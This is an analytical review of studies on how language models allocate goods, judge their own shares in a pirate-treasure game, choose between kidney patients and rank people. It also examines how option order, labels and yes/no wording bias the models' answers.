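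All three models scored higher with the fairness prompt than with no definition, but their scores still fell as the conflict with total value grew. With the mathematical prompt, GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores stayed steady. These two models could therefore meet the requirement more reliably than their answers to the fairness prompt suggested, and something in the language of allocation shifted their answers towards efficiency. Claude's scores fell with both prompts, so its results don't show whether it couldn't meet the requirement or prioritised total value.

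Each model made much the same trade-off whether the prompt described people receiving objects, siblings dividing heirlooms after a parent's death, or corporate teams receiving machines. Unlike the currency disguise in the dictator game, each description was a single line and did not change the structure of the problem. Cookson and colleagues suggest that a fuller story, such as a history of rivalry between the siblings, might have more effect.

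The layout of the valuations affected how two models allocated the goods. By default, each line of the prompt listed one person's values for all the goods. The alternative gave the same information but listed everyone's values for one good on each line. With this second layout, Claude and Gemini produced a higher total value and less fairness, while GPT-4o hardly changed. Cookson and colleagues suggest that having all the values for a good side by side makes it easier to see who values it most.

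The effect on fairness may depend on the allocation problems used, however. *Don't Try This at Home*, an earlier version of the study by Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, found that the second layout made Claude and Gemini slightly fairer and GPT-4o less fair. The introduction to the 2026 paper still describes this pattern, although the paper's results show the opposite for Claude and Gemini. The earlier version drew everyone's values from the same range, so giving each good to whoever valued it most would usually spread the goods fairly widely. In the later version, some people had higher values overall and would collect most of the goods under that method. The layout could have pushed Claude and Gemini towards this method in both versions, with opposite effects on fairness.

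Hosseini and Khanna found much larger effects from equally irrelevant changes. In two of their problems, they shuffled the order of the goods, the people or both, and some of these shuffles changed the most frequent allocation for every model except GPT-4o. Requiring answers in a fixed data format from the start, instead of converting free-form answers afterwards, changed the most frequent allocation in 3 of the 10 problems for GPT-4o and in 7 for Claude. With that format, Gemini returned the same allocation of the six goods in 99 of 100 runs, one that was envy-free, had the largest total value and was best for the worst-off person. After the researchers listed the goods in a different order, Gemini returned that allocation in only 7 runs.

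## Judging one's own share: acceptable, fair or worth swapping

The models in the allocation studies had nothing to gain from their decisions. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) made the model one of the recipients. In some prompts they asked whether its share was acceptable, and in others whether it would swap that share for someone else's. The choice of question made a large difference to the answers of people and most of the models.

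### Four pirates and a treasure

The model plays one of four pirates who have found ten items. Each item has a separate random value for each pirate, from $1 to $50. In one sample prompt, the whole treasure is worth $221 to the model, its own three items are worth $53, and the other pirates' shares are worth $87, $53 and $28.

A division among *n* people is proportional if everyone gets at least 1/*n* of the total, by their own valuation. Here a proportional share would be at least a quarter of $221, or $55.25, so the model's $53 falls just short. A weaker standard, proportionality up to one good, allows a shortfall that one more item would remove. The $53 share meets this standard, since even the $4 diamond would make up the difference. The weaker standard is useful because it can always be met, even when whole items can't be divided proportionally.

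The human answers come from *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 150 people online and paid each $1 whatever they chose. Thirty people saw only their own share and judged whether it was acceptable. The other 120 saw all four shares, and 60 of them also saw how the other pirates valued their own shares and the participant's. In each group of 60, half judged whether their share was acceptable and half chose whether to keep it or swap. Everyone answered ten questions. Han and colleagues had each model stand in for all 150 people, with the same questions in the same order, which gave about 1,500 answers per model.

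People who saw only their own share accepted 85% of proportional shares and 78% of shares one item short, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For most models, the difference was much larger. Phi-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every proportional share but at most 3% of those one item short. DeepSeek-70B, a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, was closer to people, at 82% and 72%. Han and colleagues point out that a strict model negotiating for someone could refuse a deal that this person would have accepted and that would have left everyone better off.

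### Accepting a share and wanting to keep it

The next table covers the participants who saw all four shares. Han and colleagues count both a "yes" to the first question and a refusal to swap as a judgement that the share is fair.

| | Called the share acceptable (%) | Kept the share when offered a swap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 31 |
| Phi-4 | 63 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43 | 27 |
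| Gemma 3 | 42 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25 | 46 |

Consistent respondents could produce the falls of 42 points for people and 37 for Phi-4, even though these look like a severe framing effect. A pirate with the $53 share could reasonably call it acceptable, since it is almost a quarter of the treasure, and still prefer the share worth $87. Wanting a better share doesn't make the original one unfair, although the scoring counts it as unfair.

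Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was steady because its answers to both questions usually depended on whether a better share existed, not because it was robust. It rarely accepted a share if it valued another pirate's more highly. The main exception was proportional shares when it saw only its own valuations. It accepted about 57% of these and kept about 27%.

DeepSeek-R1's rise comes entirely from the prompts that showed everyone's valuations. When the prompt showed only R1's own valuations, it kept its share in about a quarter of cases, slightly less often than it called the share acceptable. When the prompt also showed how a swap would affect the other pirate, R1 kept its share in about two thirds of cases. Han and colleagues attribute this to R1's preference for swaps that leave neither side worse off. It took only 35% of the available swaps that would benefit itself and hurt the other pirate, compared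 with 72% for people and over 99% for Phi-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. R1 probably kept its share to avoid harming the other pirate, and the scoring counted this as satisfaction with the share.

### The standard behind each answer

Han and colleagues argue that the question a model is asked determines which standard of fairness it applies. To support this, they examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4, using GPT-OSS-120B to label the main criterion behind each answer.

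| What the model saw | Question | Main criterion | Answers using it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share only | Acceptable? | Proportionality | 75–100 |
| All shares, own valuations | Acceptable? | Proportionality | 28–47 |
| All shares, everyone's valuations | Acceptable? | Envy-freeness | 56–95 |
| All shares, either set of valuations | Keep or swap? | Own payoff | 65–97 |

The last row leaves out envy-free divisions, in which nobody prefers another's share. For those divisions, the models usually appealed to envy-freeness whichever question they were asked.

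The labels may not be fully reliable, because the labelling model also saw the question and the fairness standard that the division met, and could have guessed the criterion from either. A second labelling model, DeepSeek-R1, chose the same criterion for 77.5% of answers, but it was given the same prompt, so it had the same hints. Han and colleagues found that it sometimes named the standard the division was known to meet instead of the one used in the reasoning. This error is most likely to affect the finding about envy-free divisions.

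The question also can't be the only influence, since the second and third rows of the table share a question but differ in their main criterion. The layout of the prompts may explain part of the difference. The sample prompts that give only the model's own valuations also state the total value of the treasure, which makes it easy to check for a quarter share. The sample prompts with everyone's valuations omit the total, so the model would first have to add up its values for all four shares, but it can check for envy by comparing numbers already in the prompt.

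The human study gives better evidence that the question matters, because it relies on choices instead of stated reasons. Hosseini and colleagues tested which features of a division best predicted people's answers. When people were asked whether their share was acceptable, the best predictors were mostly measures of its size relative to the whole treasure. When they were asked whether to swap, the best predictor was usually the most they could gain by swapping. Running the same analysis on the models' answers would avoid the problem with the labels.

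### Which changes were only changes of wording?

Han and colleagues conclude that the two questions are "different decision problems, not merely different wordings of the same problem". The $53 share supports this conclusion, so this is a changed question in the sense used earlier.

They also argue that the models respond to more than phrasing, because their behavior stays stable when a change in the prompt leaves the decision unchanged. To check that, we have to identify which changes in the study only restate the decision.

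Two small edits to the question lowered models' approval of shares. One replaced "acceptable" with "fair", though its effect was weaker in the most advanced reasoning models. The other asked about the "allocation" instead of the "share". But both edits also change the question's meaning. Several people in the human study remarked that an acceptable share "doesn't necessarily mean that it was fair for the whole crew", and the word "allocation" brings in what the other pirates received. Wording can also affect models more than people. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found models less willing to call a patient "at fault" than "responsible" for being denied a transplant, while people showed no comparable difference.

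The closest thing to rewording the question is changing the story while keeping the numbers. Han and colleagues turned the pirates into burglars, siblings, competitors or refugees, and the treasure into competition prizes or disaster relief. They tested five of the models this way, leaving out DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Turning pirates into burglars had almost no effect on four of the five, with a statistically significant change in only 1 of 40 comparisons across all the kinds of share. Cookson and colleagues likewise found that the story made little difference when models divided heirlooms or machines among other people.

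Some other changes had large effects. The table shows several of the biggest, as the percentage of shares that a model judged fair.

| Change | Model | Kind of share | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirates to burglars | Gemma 3 | From an envy-free division | 75 | 49 |
| Pirates to refugees | Phi-4 | Proportional | 100 | 27 |
| Pirates to refugees | Gemini 2.5 Flash | One item short of proportional | 8 | 38 |
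| Selfish persona | Phi-4 | Proportional | 100 | 3 |
| Generous persona | Gemini 2.5 Pro | At least half the treasure | 100 | 37 |
| Generous persona | Gemini 2.5 Pro | One item short of proportional | 0 | 37 |

(The first row combines both questions. The others come from prompts that showed only the model's own share.)

Gemma 3's shift is the clearest case of instability, since a burglar who finds treasure has the same reasons to share it as a pirate. The original story seems to be the exception. In that story, Gemma was a pirate with treasure and approved of 75% of envy-free divisions, compared with 49% to 62% in every other setting, including one where the pirates had won their items in a competition.

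The refugee story changes more than the wording, because its items include food packets, a tent and a water container. People who need such things may judge a share by whether it is enough to live on. That could justify either a stricter or a more lenient standard, and the two models in the table moved in opposite directions.

The personas change the model's instructions. Phi-4 was told that it was "a selfish person who only cares about their own well-being", so it was arguably following instructions when it rejected an equal share. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to the generous persona also makes sense, because a generous person might object to taking half the treasure and be content with a little less than a quarter.

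Han and colleagues report that, with few exceptions, neither the setting nor the persona consistently raised or lowered approval. This is true of the averages, but opposite shifts can cancel out in them, as in ManagerBench's totals. When prompts showed Gemini 2.5 Pro only its own share, its average approval across the five kinds of share went from 40% to 38% under the generous persona, while its approval of the largest shares fell by 63 points.

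The argument about phrasing therefore holds for most of the models on the cleanest test, the burglars, but not for Gemma. However, the study never paraphrased the two main questions, for example by asking "Are you willing to accept this share?" The tables for changed settings also combine the answers to both questions whenever the model saw all four shares, so they can't show whether the gap between accepting and keeping a share is the same in every story.

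### Swaps that help both sides

The prompts that list everyone's valuations also test efficiency, because a swap can make both pirates better off when they value the items differently. All seven models took at least 80% of the swaps that left both sides at least as well off, and five took 34 of the 40 (85%). People took 19 of the 40 (47.5%).

The human figure depends on whether we count swaps in which one pirate only breaks even. Hosseini and colleagues counted only swaps in which both pirates gained, and people took 19 of those 35, or 54%. The five models that took 34 swaps would still be well ahead on this count, with at least 29 of the 35, or 83%.

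Han and colleagues take this as further evidence that models put more weight on efficiency than people do. But a model that cared only about its own payoff would take these swaps too. Phi-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra each took 186 of the 187 available swaps that helped them at another pirate's expense, so self-interest is enough to explain their behavior. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, took 85% of the swaps that hurt nobody but only 35% of the selfish ones, so it must have given some weight to the other pirate's loss.

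A better test of concern for others is a swap that leaves the model worse off and another pirate better off. Six of the seven models never made one, and Gemma 3 did so once in 41 opportunities. People did so 7 times, or 17%. When people couldn't see the others' valuations, they gave up a share for one they valued less in 8 of 289 cases, or about 3%. They may have become kinder once they could see whom they were helping. But they also took longer to answer when the others' valuations were shown, so some of the seven swaps may have been mistakes. *Epistemic vs. Counterfactual Fairness in Allocation of Resources* (2022) reported an earlier experiment with the same kind of question, in which some people swapped away the most valuable share even though they could check that it was the best.

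The models' self-interest may also come from the role they were given. The model plays a pirate, is told what each share is worth to it and is asked whether it "would like" to swap, which encourages it to pick the largest number. The older models that divided goods among other people had no share of their own, and they often chose the largest total. A model that keeps everything it can as a pirate might therefore still divide goods efficiently among others, but finding out would require testing the same model in both roles.

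## Allocating scarce treatment to patients

A hospital with one donor kidney and two patients who need it can't divide the kidney, so one patient has to go without. Ethical guidance for such decisions usually draws on three principles: produce the greatest total benefit, treat people equally, and give priority to whoever is worst off.

Suppose a hospital has one course of a drug and two patients, Maya and Omar. Without the drug, Maya will live for one month and Omar for five years. The drug would add two years to Maya's life or ten to Omar's. Treating Omar produces the greatest total benefit, but the third principle favours Maya because she is worse off. Equal treatment favours a lottery, which adds six years on average, four fewer than treating Omar. Treating Maya adds eight fewer. If a prompt offers only the two patients as options, a model that would choose a lottery has to pick one of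 them, and its answer will look as if it follows one of the other principles.

### "Justice" in rare-disease cases

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 208 short cases, each ending in a choice between two actions that a clinician could defend. In one case, a woman whose legs are stiffening asks for an experimental gene therapy that might help her walk or might cause irreversible harm. The alternative is supportive care. The models had to answer A or B without explanation.

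Each action had a hidden label for the value it served. The four main labels were autonomy (respecting the patient's decision), beneficence (improving the patient's health), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (allocating scarce resources fairly). A value's win rate is how often a model chose it in cases that offered it. Justice had the highest win rate in every model, from 57% in Qwen3-14B to 70% in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. Based on the paper's counts, at least 119 cases offered a justice option. With 119 cases, a rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so Qwen3-14B may not favour justice.

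Zhao and colleagues also divided justice into need, equity, equality and overall benefit. Equality accounted for the largest share of the justice choices, and the researchers conclude that models favour equal distribution over medical need.

The models never saw the labels, so the word "justice" can't have influenced their choices, but the labels may misdescribe those choices. The paper defines equality by whether a therapy costing, for example, $2 million a year is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. Under that definition, refusing to fund the therapy can count as choosing equality. Refusing might also produce the greatest total benefit, because the money could save more years of life elsewhere. The "equality" option would then also be the efficient one, and the result could reflect a preference for using money efficiently more than a preference for equal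 shares.

Another weakness of the claim about need is that the published comparisons set justice against the other main values, and none directly compares an equality option with a need option.

Zhao and colleagues checked the labels. They gave GPT-4.1 a pair of values to build each case around, then used an automated method to score which values each action promoted or opposed. They kept most of the cases in which the scores matched the intended values. Six reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds then edited or removed implausible and one-sided cases. These steps make gross errors less likely, but they can't show whether refusing an expensive drug is really about equality, because the automated scoring used the same definitions.

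The study also reports that choices depend on who is deciding. Three GPT models had 5.7 times the odds of choosing an autonomy option when the decision-maker was an individual instead of a committee. But the individuals and committees were deciding different cases. Of the 119 justice cases, 108 involved a committee, so the models chose between autonomy and justice mainly in committee cases. They usually chose justice, which could explain much of the difference in odds.

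Zhao and colleagues report no rewording, no swap of the two options and no repeated runs, so the robustness of their results is unknown.

### Choosing between two kidney patients

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine models choices that earlier researchers had put to people. In each choice, two patients need the only available kidney, and whoever doesn't get it will probably die within a year. In the first experiment, 14 pairs of patients varied in age, daily drinks before diagnosis and number of dependent children. Each model answered all 14 questions in one conversation, and the researchers repeated this 60 times.

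When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people, who preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers. They disagreed more about dependents. Given two 32-year-old parents who didn't drink, GPT-4o always chose the one with two children, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the parent with one child in 92% of runs.

A second experiment tested which patient features matter most. It compared every pair among eight patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. The 289 human participants generally put age before drinking, so they preferred a young heavy drinker to an old light drinker in the same health. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash preferred the old light drinker. Both DeepSeek models favored the younger patient regardless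 of drinking or health. The human participants sometimes chose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer.

Choices based on age or drinking can reflect values other than efficiency. A younger patient usually has more years to gain, but someone might also favour her because she has had fewer years of life so far. Another set of cases measured efficiency more directly by stating how many years each patient would gain. In the cases where people disagreed, models gave more weight than people did to years gained and to working hours after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list. This is some evidence that the models favour total benefit more than people do.

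Dickerson and colleagues then varied the first experiment without changing the facts about the patients. They asked about each pair in a new conversation, reordered the pairs, or described Patient B before Patient A. For six of the models, the table shows in how many of the 14 pairs the preferred patient changed.

| Model | New conversation | Pairs reordered | Patient B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 2 | 5 |
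| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the changes came from the seven pairs in which the patients had different numbers of dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku reversed five of those seven choices when Patient B came first, so its apparent preference for patients with fewer children is unreliable.

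In the second experiment, removing the earlier questions and answers changed how the models ranked the patients' features. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku now ranked age above drinking. When choosing between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same health, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked whichever one the prompt called Patient A.

Dickerson and colleagues also report that changing the temperature reversed most models' choices in pairs 6 and 9. The reversals look like a recording error. In pair 6, GPT-4o chose Patient A in every run at temperature 1 and Patient B in every run at temperature 0, although a lower temperature should only make a model's most common answer more common. Swapping the results for pairs 6 and 9 at one of the temperatures would remove nearly all the reversals.

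### When the model may flip a coin

Without a third option, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of a model's answers, depending on the model. The human figure measures disagreement between people, while each model's figure measures variation between its own runs, so the difference doesn't show that a typical person is less decisive than a model.

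Dickerson and colleagues tested indecision more directly by adding "Flip a coin" to the 14 pairs. People chose it at a fairly steady rate across the pairs, while most models hardly used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, but still much less than people did. The researchers also tried replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". Since each gives a different reason for not choosing, these are not restatements. They changed the rates for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare overall. (The next section covers abstention outside medicine.)

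Training had more effect than wording. Four open models that had never expressed indecision began to do so after further training on 3,960 human decisions. But more than 60% of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, so the models had not learned when people are indecisive.

### Responsible for the illness, but given an equal chance

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* found the opposite pattern, with models usually choosing to decide randomly which of two patients should get a kidney. Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 newer models, seven of them both with and without reasoning. Patient B had a habit that can damage the kidneys, such as smoking or heavy drinking, and Patient A didn't. The models judged whether B was responsible and chose who should get the kidney from three options: Patient A, Patient B or "Decide Randomly".

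In one scenario, the models rated B's responsibility for the habit at 4.43 out of 5 on average, almost the same as the average of 4.42 among people. In another scenario, which included the allocation question, the models decided randomly in 82.6% of answers, while 67.6% of people gave the kidney to A.

These figures come from different scenarios, and in parts of the second scenario, B had no easy way to know the risk. The fairest comparison therefore uses the condition in which B did know. In that condition, the models rated B's responsibility for the habit at 6.38 out of 7, above the human average of about 5.95, but gave the kidney to A in only 24.2% of answers.

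Since these are different questions, someone can hold a smoker responsible for smoking and still think that a doctor shouldn't consider it when deciding whom to treat. The models' other ratings fit this view. Their agreement ratings for the claim that deciding on the basis of B's habit would be unfair were 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people. Hosseini and colleagues therefore describe the models as internally consistent but following a different principle from most people.

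The result also can't show how much total benefit the models would give up for equal treatment. According to the prompt, B has quit, is unlikely to relapse and has the same prospects as A, so a lottery between them sacrifices no expected years of life, unlike one between Maya and Omar.

The two kidney studies may differ partly because only the later one told models that the patients had equal prospects. Hosseini and colleagues point out that patients in the earlier study differed in features such as age, which gave models a legitimate reason to choose. But some pairs in that study differed only in drinking, and most models still picked the lighter drinker. Those prompts didn't mention the patients' prospects, so a model could have inferred that the heavier drinker would do worse. Stating that the prospects are equal rules out that inference. However, the studies used mostly different models,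 so this explanation is untested.

Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning always chose randomly between kidney patients. In a version about hip replacements, where smoking raises the risk of infection and slow healing, it gave the operation to the non-smoker in 85% of runs. Most models still chose randomly.

Hosseini and colleagues also renamed the random option for five models. The models chose it in 79.3% of answers when it was called "decide randomly", 77.8% when it was "leave it to chance", 73.5% when it was "flip a coin" and 59.1% when it was "decline to choose". The first three names describe much the same action, and their rates differ by at most 6 points. Declining to choose is a different action because it doesn't give each patient an equal chance.

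Conversation history mattered more. When all the models answered each question in a new conversation, random choices fell from 83% to 64%. Randomising was still the most common answer, but how often models chose it depended partly on the earlier questions and answers. The study doesn't report swapping the order of the patients, and Patient A is always the one without the habit. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A, so it could have been favouring either the blameless patient or the first one listed.

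### Cycles in a ranking

Emergency departments often have to rank many patients. One method is to ask a model to compare two patients at a time and then combine the answers into a ranking, but the answers may be inconsistent. Suppose a model puts Ana before Ben because she is in more danger, Ben before Cal for the same reason, and Cal before Ana because he would benefit more. These choices form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all three. The order of treatment then depends on how the software breaks the cycle.

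Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measure this problem with the coefficient of consistency,

*ζ* = 1 − *T* / *T*ₘₐₓ,

where *T* is the number of three-person cycles and *T*ₘₐₓ is the largest number possible. Ten patients form 120 groups of three, of which at most 40 can be cycles. If 12 are, *ζ* is 0.7. A model that decided every pair by a coin flip would produce about 30 cycles, for a *ζ* of 0.25.

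A second measure, Kendall's *τ*, compares complete rankings from separate runs. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A model can form no cycles and still have a low *τ*, for example if it picks a random order at the start of each run and keeps to it.

Pokharel and colleagues compared how Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models ranked emergency patients and people who needed homelessness services. Llama always formed the fewest cycles (the highest *ζ*), while Qwen's rankings agreed most between runs. DeepSeek often came between them on both measures. A hospital that chose a model only for having the fewest cycles would therefore pick Llama, but its patients' places in the queue would change more between runs than with Qwen.

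Neither measure captures sensitivity to wording when all the answers come from the same prompt.

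## Option order, answer format and the choice to abstain

In the kidney studies, some models picked whichever patient the prompt called Patient A. This habit may hide a preference between the patients, or the model may not have one. Asking each question in both orders (counterbalancing) shows how much the answer depends on position.

### Separating preference from position

Suppose a model chooses between a cheap supplier and a safer one. Let *q*₁ be the rate at which it picks the cheap supplier when that option comes first, and *q*₂ the rate when it comes second. The mean,

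(*q*₁ + *q*₂) / 2,

estimates the model's preference, because each supplier has the favoured position half the time. The difference, *q*₁ − *q*₂, estimates the position bias. It is positive if the model favours the first option and negative if it favours the second.

If the model picks the cheap supplier in 100% of runs when that supplier is listed first and 0% when it is listed second, the mean is 50% and the difference between the two orders is 100 percentage points. The model picks the first option every time, so its answers don't show which supplier it prefers. A researcher who always listed the cheap supplier first would report that the model always puts cost ahead of safety.

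If a model picks the cheap supplier in 100% of runs when it is listed in one position and 60% when it is listed in the other, the mean is 80% and the difference is 40 points. This model prefers the cheap supplier, since it picks that supplier in most runs even when it is listed in the worse position.

The mean can still mislead if the rates combine different decisions. Suppose the 100% and 60% come from 100 supplier decisions, each answered once in each order. The model picked the cheap supplier in both orders in 60 decisions and whichever option came first in the other 40, so the mean of 80% doesn't describe either group. Researchers can see this only if they compare the two answers to each decision. Randomising the order, as ManagerBench did, doesn't show which answers depended on position.

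The size of the difference also depends on how close the decision is. Suppose that coming first adds 2 to an option's log-odds and coming second subtracts 2. If the model is otherwise indifferent, it picks the cheap supplier in 88% of runs when that supplier comes first and 12% when it comes second, a difference of 76 points. If the model would pick the cheap supplier in 98% of runs without any bias, the rates are 99.7% and 87%, a difference of 13 points. A strong position bias can therefore look small in a test made up of easy decisions.

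The first option usually carries the letter A or the number 1, so a preference for the label can look like a preference for the position. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, varied label and position separately. In their scenarios, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it must kill one of two groups. When they labelled the first scenario "Case 2" and the second "Case 1", Llama 2 7B strongly preferred "Case 1", whatever its content. When the labels were "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all its valid answers were "(B)".

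This habit looked like a set of moral views because the original scenarios did not spread the groups' characteristics evenly across the two labels. For example, if "Case 1" spares the younger group in 60% of scenarios, a model that always answers "Case 1" seems to favour the young. Changing the labels to letters reversed nearly all of Llama 2's estimated preferences. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some models chose at random on several characteristics.

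### Indifference or inattention

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that a model can have real preferences and still show order effects. In their view, an indifferent model falls back on one letter because a forced choice has no option for indifference, so "always pick A" is a strategy for expressing it. Averaging over the two orders then gives each option a 50% rate, which is the right result for an indifferent model.

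The researchers tested 23 models on pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They used the answers to estimate how much each model values each outcome. (The section "Do unstable answers reveal preferences?" examines this method.) In a wide range of models, the estimates predicted held-out choices markedly better when the researchers averaged the answers over both orders of each pair. Order effects were rarer in larger models. In a sample of pairs without a clearly preferred outcome, GPT-4o often favoured answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured answer B.

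But a model that ignores the content of the options also has a mean of 50%. If it answers "A" to every question, its mean is 50% on every pair, even when one option is a small gift and the other is a disaster.

The improvement in prediction doesn't show whether the model is indifferent or inattentive. Before averaging, an answer of "A" partly reflects which outcome came first, and removing that noise should improve prediction in either case. A better test would check whether the model's other choices imply similar values for the outcomes in pairs decided by position. Suppose a model firmly prefers a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to an umbrella, but answers "A" when choosing between the car and the umbrella in either order. Indifference would be a poor explanation for that answer.

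The finding about larger models also fits both interpretations, since these models may have more definite preferences or may just read the options more reliably.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides better evidence because it measures preference and bias separately. The study gave ten recent models moral dilemmas, each with two courses of action. In separate conversations, the models rated the acceptability of each course on numerical scales, so no option came first and no answer was "yes" or "no". Huang compared these ratings with the models' answers to forced-choice questions. Answer format had the largest effect when the two courses had similar ratings, and no effect when one was rated clearly higher.

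This supports Mazeika and colleagues' claim that order effects don't rule out preferences. It doesn't show that models use a letter to express indifference, because a constant bias towards one answer would also affect close decisions most, as in the supplier example.

Huang's results also show why a low average bias can be misleading. Gemini 3 Flash had an average bias near zero, but only three of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close decisions for it, and two opposing biases offset each other in the average. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had a similar average even though 17 of the 18 were close decisions, so its low bias is much better evidence of robustness.

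### Improving one of the options

One way to test whether a model is indifferent between two options is to make one of them better. In an example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It picked the money in both orders when the amount was raised to $10,000, and the car in both when it was lowered to $1,000. GPT-4o was therefore not ignoring the options, at least in this example.

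The small-improvement test is a stricter version. If a model is exactly indifferent between two options, slightly improving one should make the model prefer it. For example, a model that values the car at exactly $3,000 and prefers more money to less should choose $3,100 over the car. If it still answers "A" in both orders, exact indifference can't be the whole explanation.

The changes of $2,000 and $7,000 in the car example are too large for this test. GPT-4o might have answered "A" in both orders for every amount from $1,500 to $8,000. Those answers could come from what decision theorists call a preferential gap, in which the model doesn't rank the options and a small improvement to one doesn't make the model prefer it. They could also come from a precise value for the car and a position bias strong enough to outweigh a few thousand dollars.

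| Why the model picks A in both orders | After a small improvement | After a large improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact indifference | Picks the improved option | Picks the improved option |
| Preferential gap | Still picks A | Picks the improved option |
| Strong position bias | Still picks A | Picks the improved option |
| Ignores the content | Still picks A | Still picks A |

The test can't distinguish a gap from a strong position bias. Rating each option separately, as in Huang's study, could help because it removes the effect of order. The table also relies on the model's choices being nearly free of randomness. If they are partly random, a small improvement might raise a rate from 50% to only 52%, which would take thousands of runs to detect.

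Position bias also makes estimates of the dollar value a model places on safety less precise. Suppose a model picks the cheaper, less safe supplier once the saving reaches $50,000 if that supplier is listed first, but only at $120,000 if it is listed second. Between these amounts, the model's choice depends on the order of the options. Reporting that the model values the extra safety at $85,000 would give the correct average but omit the $70,000 range.

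### Answering "yes" or "no"

Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem, because a model may favour one of the words. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The first of their experiments used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen of the dilemmas set costs and benefits against a moral rule, as in deciding whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*.

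In a second experiment, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas to test whether the wording affected the answers. 404 Media's article on the research, *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One question is whether you leave the call to help, and the other is whether you stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both is inconsistent, because the first "no" means staying and the second means leaving.

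The arithmetic for position bias also works for yes/no answers. If a model helps the roommate in 40% of runs when "yes" means helping and 70% when "no" means helping, the mean rate of helping is 55% and the bias towards "no" is 30 points.

Most of the models, unlike people, were biased towards "no". GPT-4o was the exception, according to an earlier version of the study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder. 404 Media reports that in a third experiment, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from the online forum Reddit, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. With a gap of 33.7 points, a model that supports an action half the time on average would support it in about 33% of answers when "yes" means support and 67% when "no" does. A model tested with a single question about a cost-benefit decision could therefore look either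 reluctant or eager to break a rule for a greater total benefit, depending on which answer means support.

Some pairs of questions may not be exact opposites, however. 404 Media also describes the Reddit questions as asking whether someone would be wrong to do something and whether they would be wrong not to do it. A person who thinks neither choice is wrong can consistently answer "no" to both. But people showed only a small gap, which suggests that they mostly treated the questions as opposites. The imperfect pairing therefore explains the models' larger gaps only if the models understood the questions differently than people did.

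The models also favoured inaction, a tendency called omission bias. 404 Media reports that, in questions about helping others, people chose to help about half the time whether or not helping required a change of course. The models also chose to help about half the time when it required a change, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. In the factory example, a model with this bias might recommend keeping an existing second inspection but advise against introducing one at the same cost. Those two cases differ in their facts as well as their wording, so the different advice could also reflect a reasonable concern about disrupting a working system.

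Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Dolan reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had strong biases, but the version without this training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This comparison covers only one family of models.

Huang extended the research to newer models and found that the bias has different causes in different models. With "yes" printed before "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning supported the cost-benefit action 91 points less often when "yes" meant support than when "no" did. The published estimates imply a gap of 49 points with "no" printed first. The 70-point average of the two gaps measures the model's preference for the word "no". The remaining 21 points of the 91-point gap come from a preference for the last answer printed. Huang marks these estimates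 as less certain because some of the model's answers were unusable. Letting the model reason reduced the 91-point gap by 70 points.

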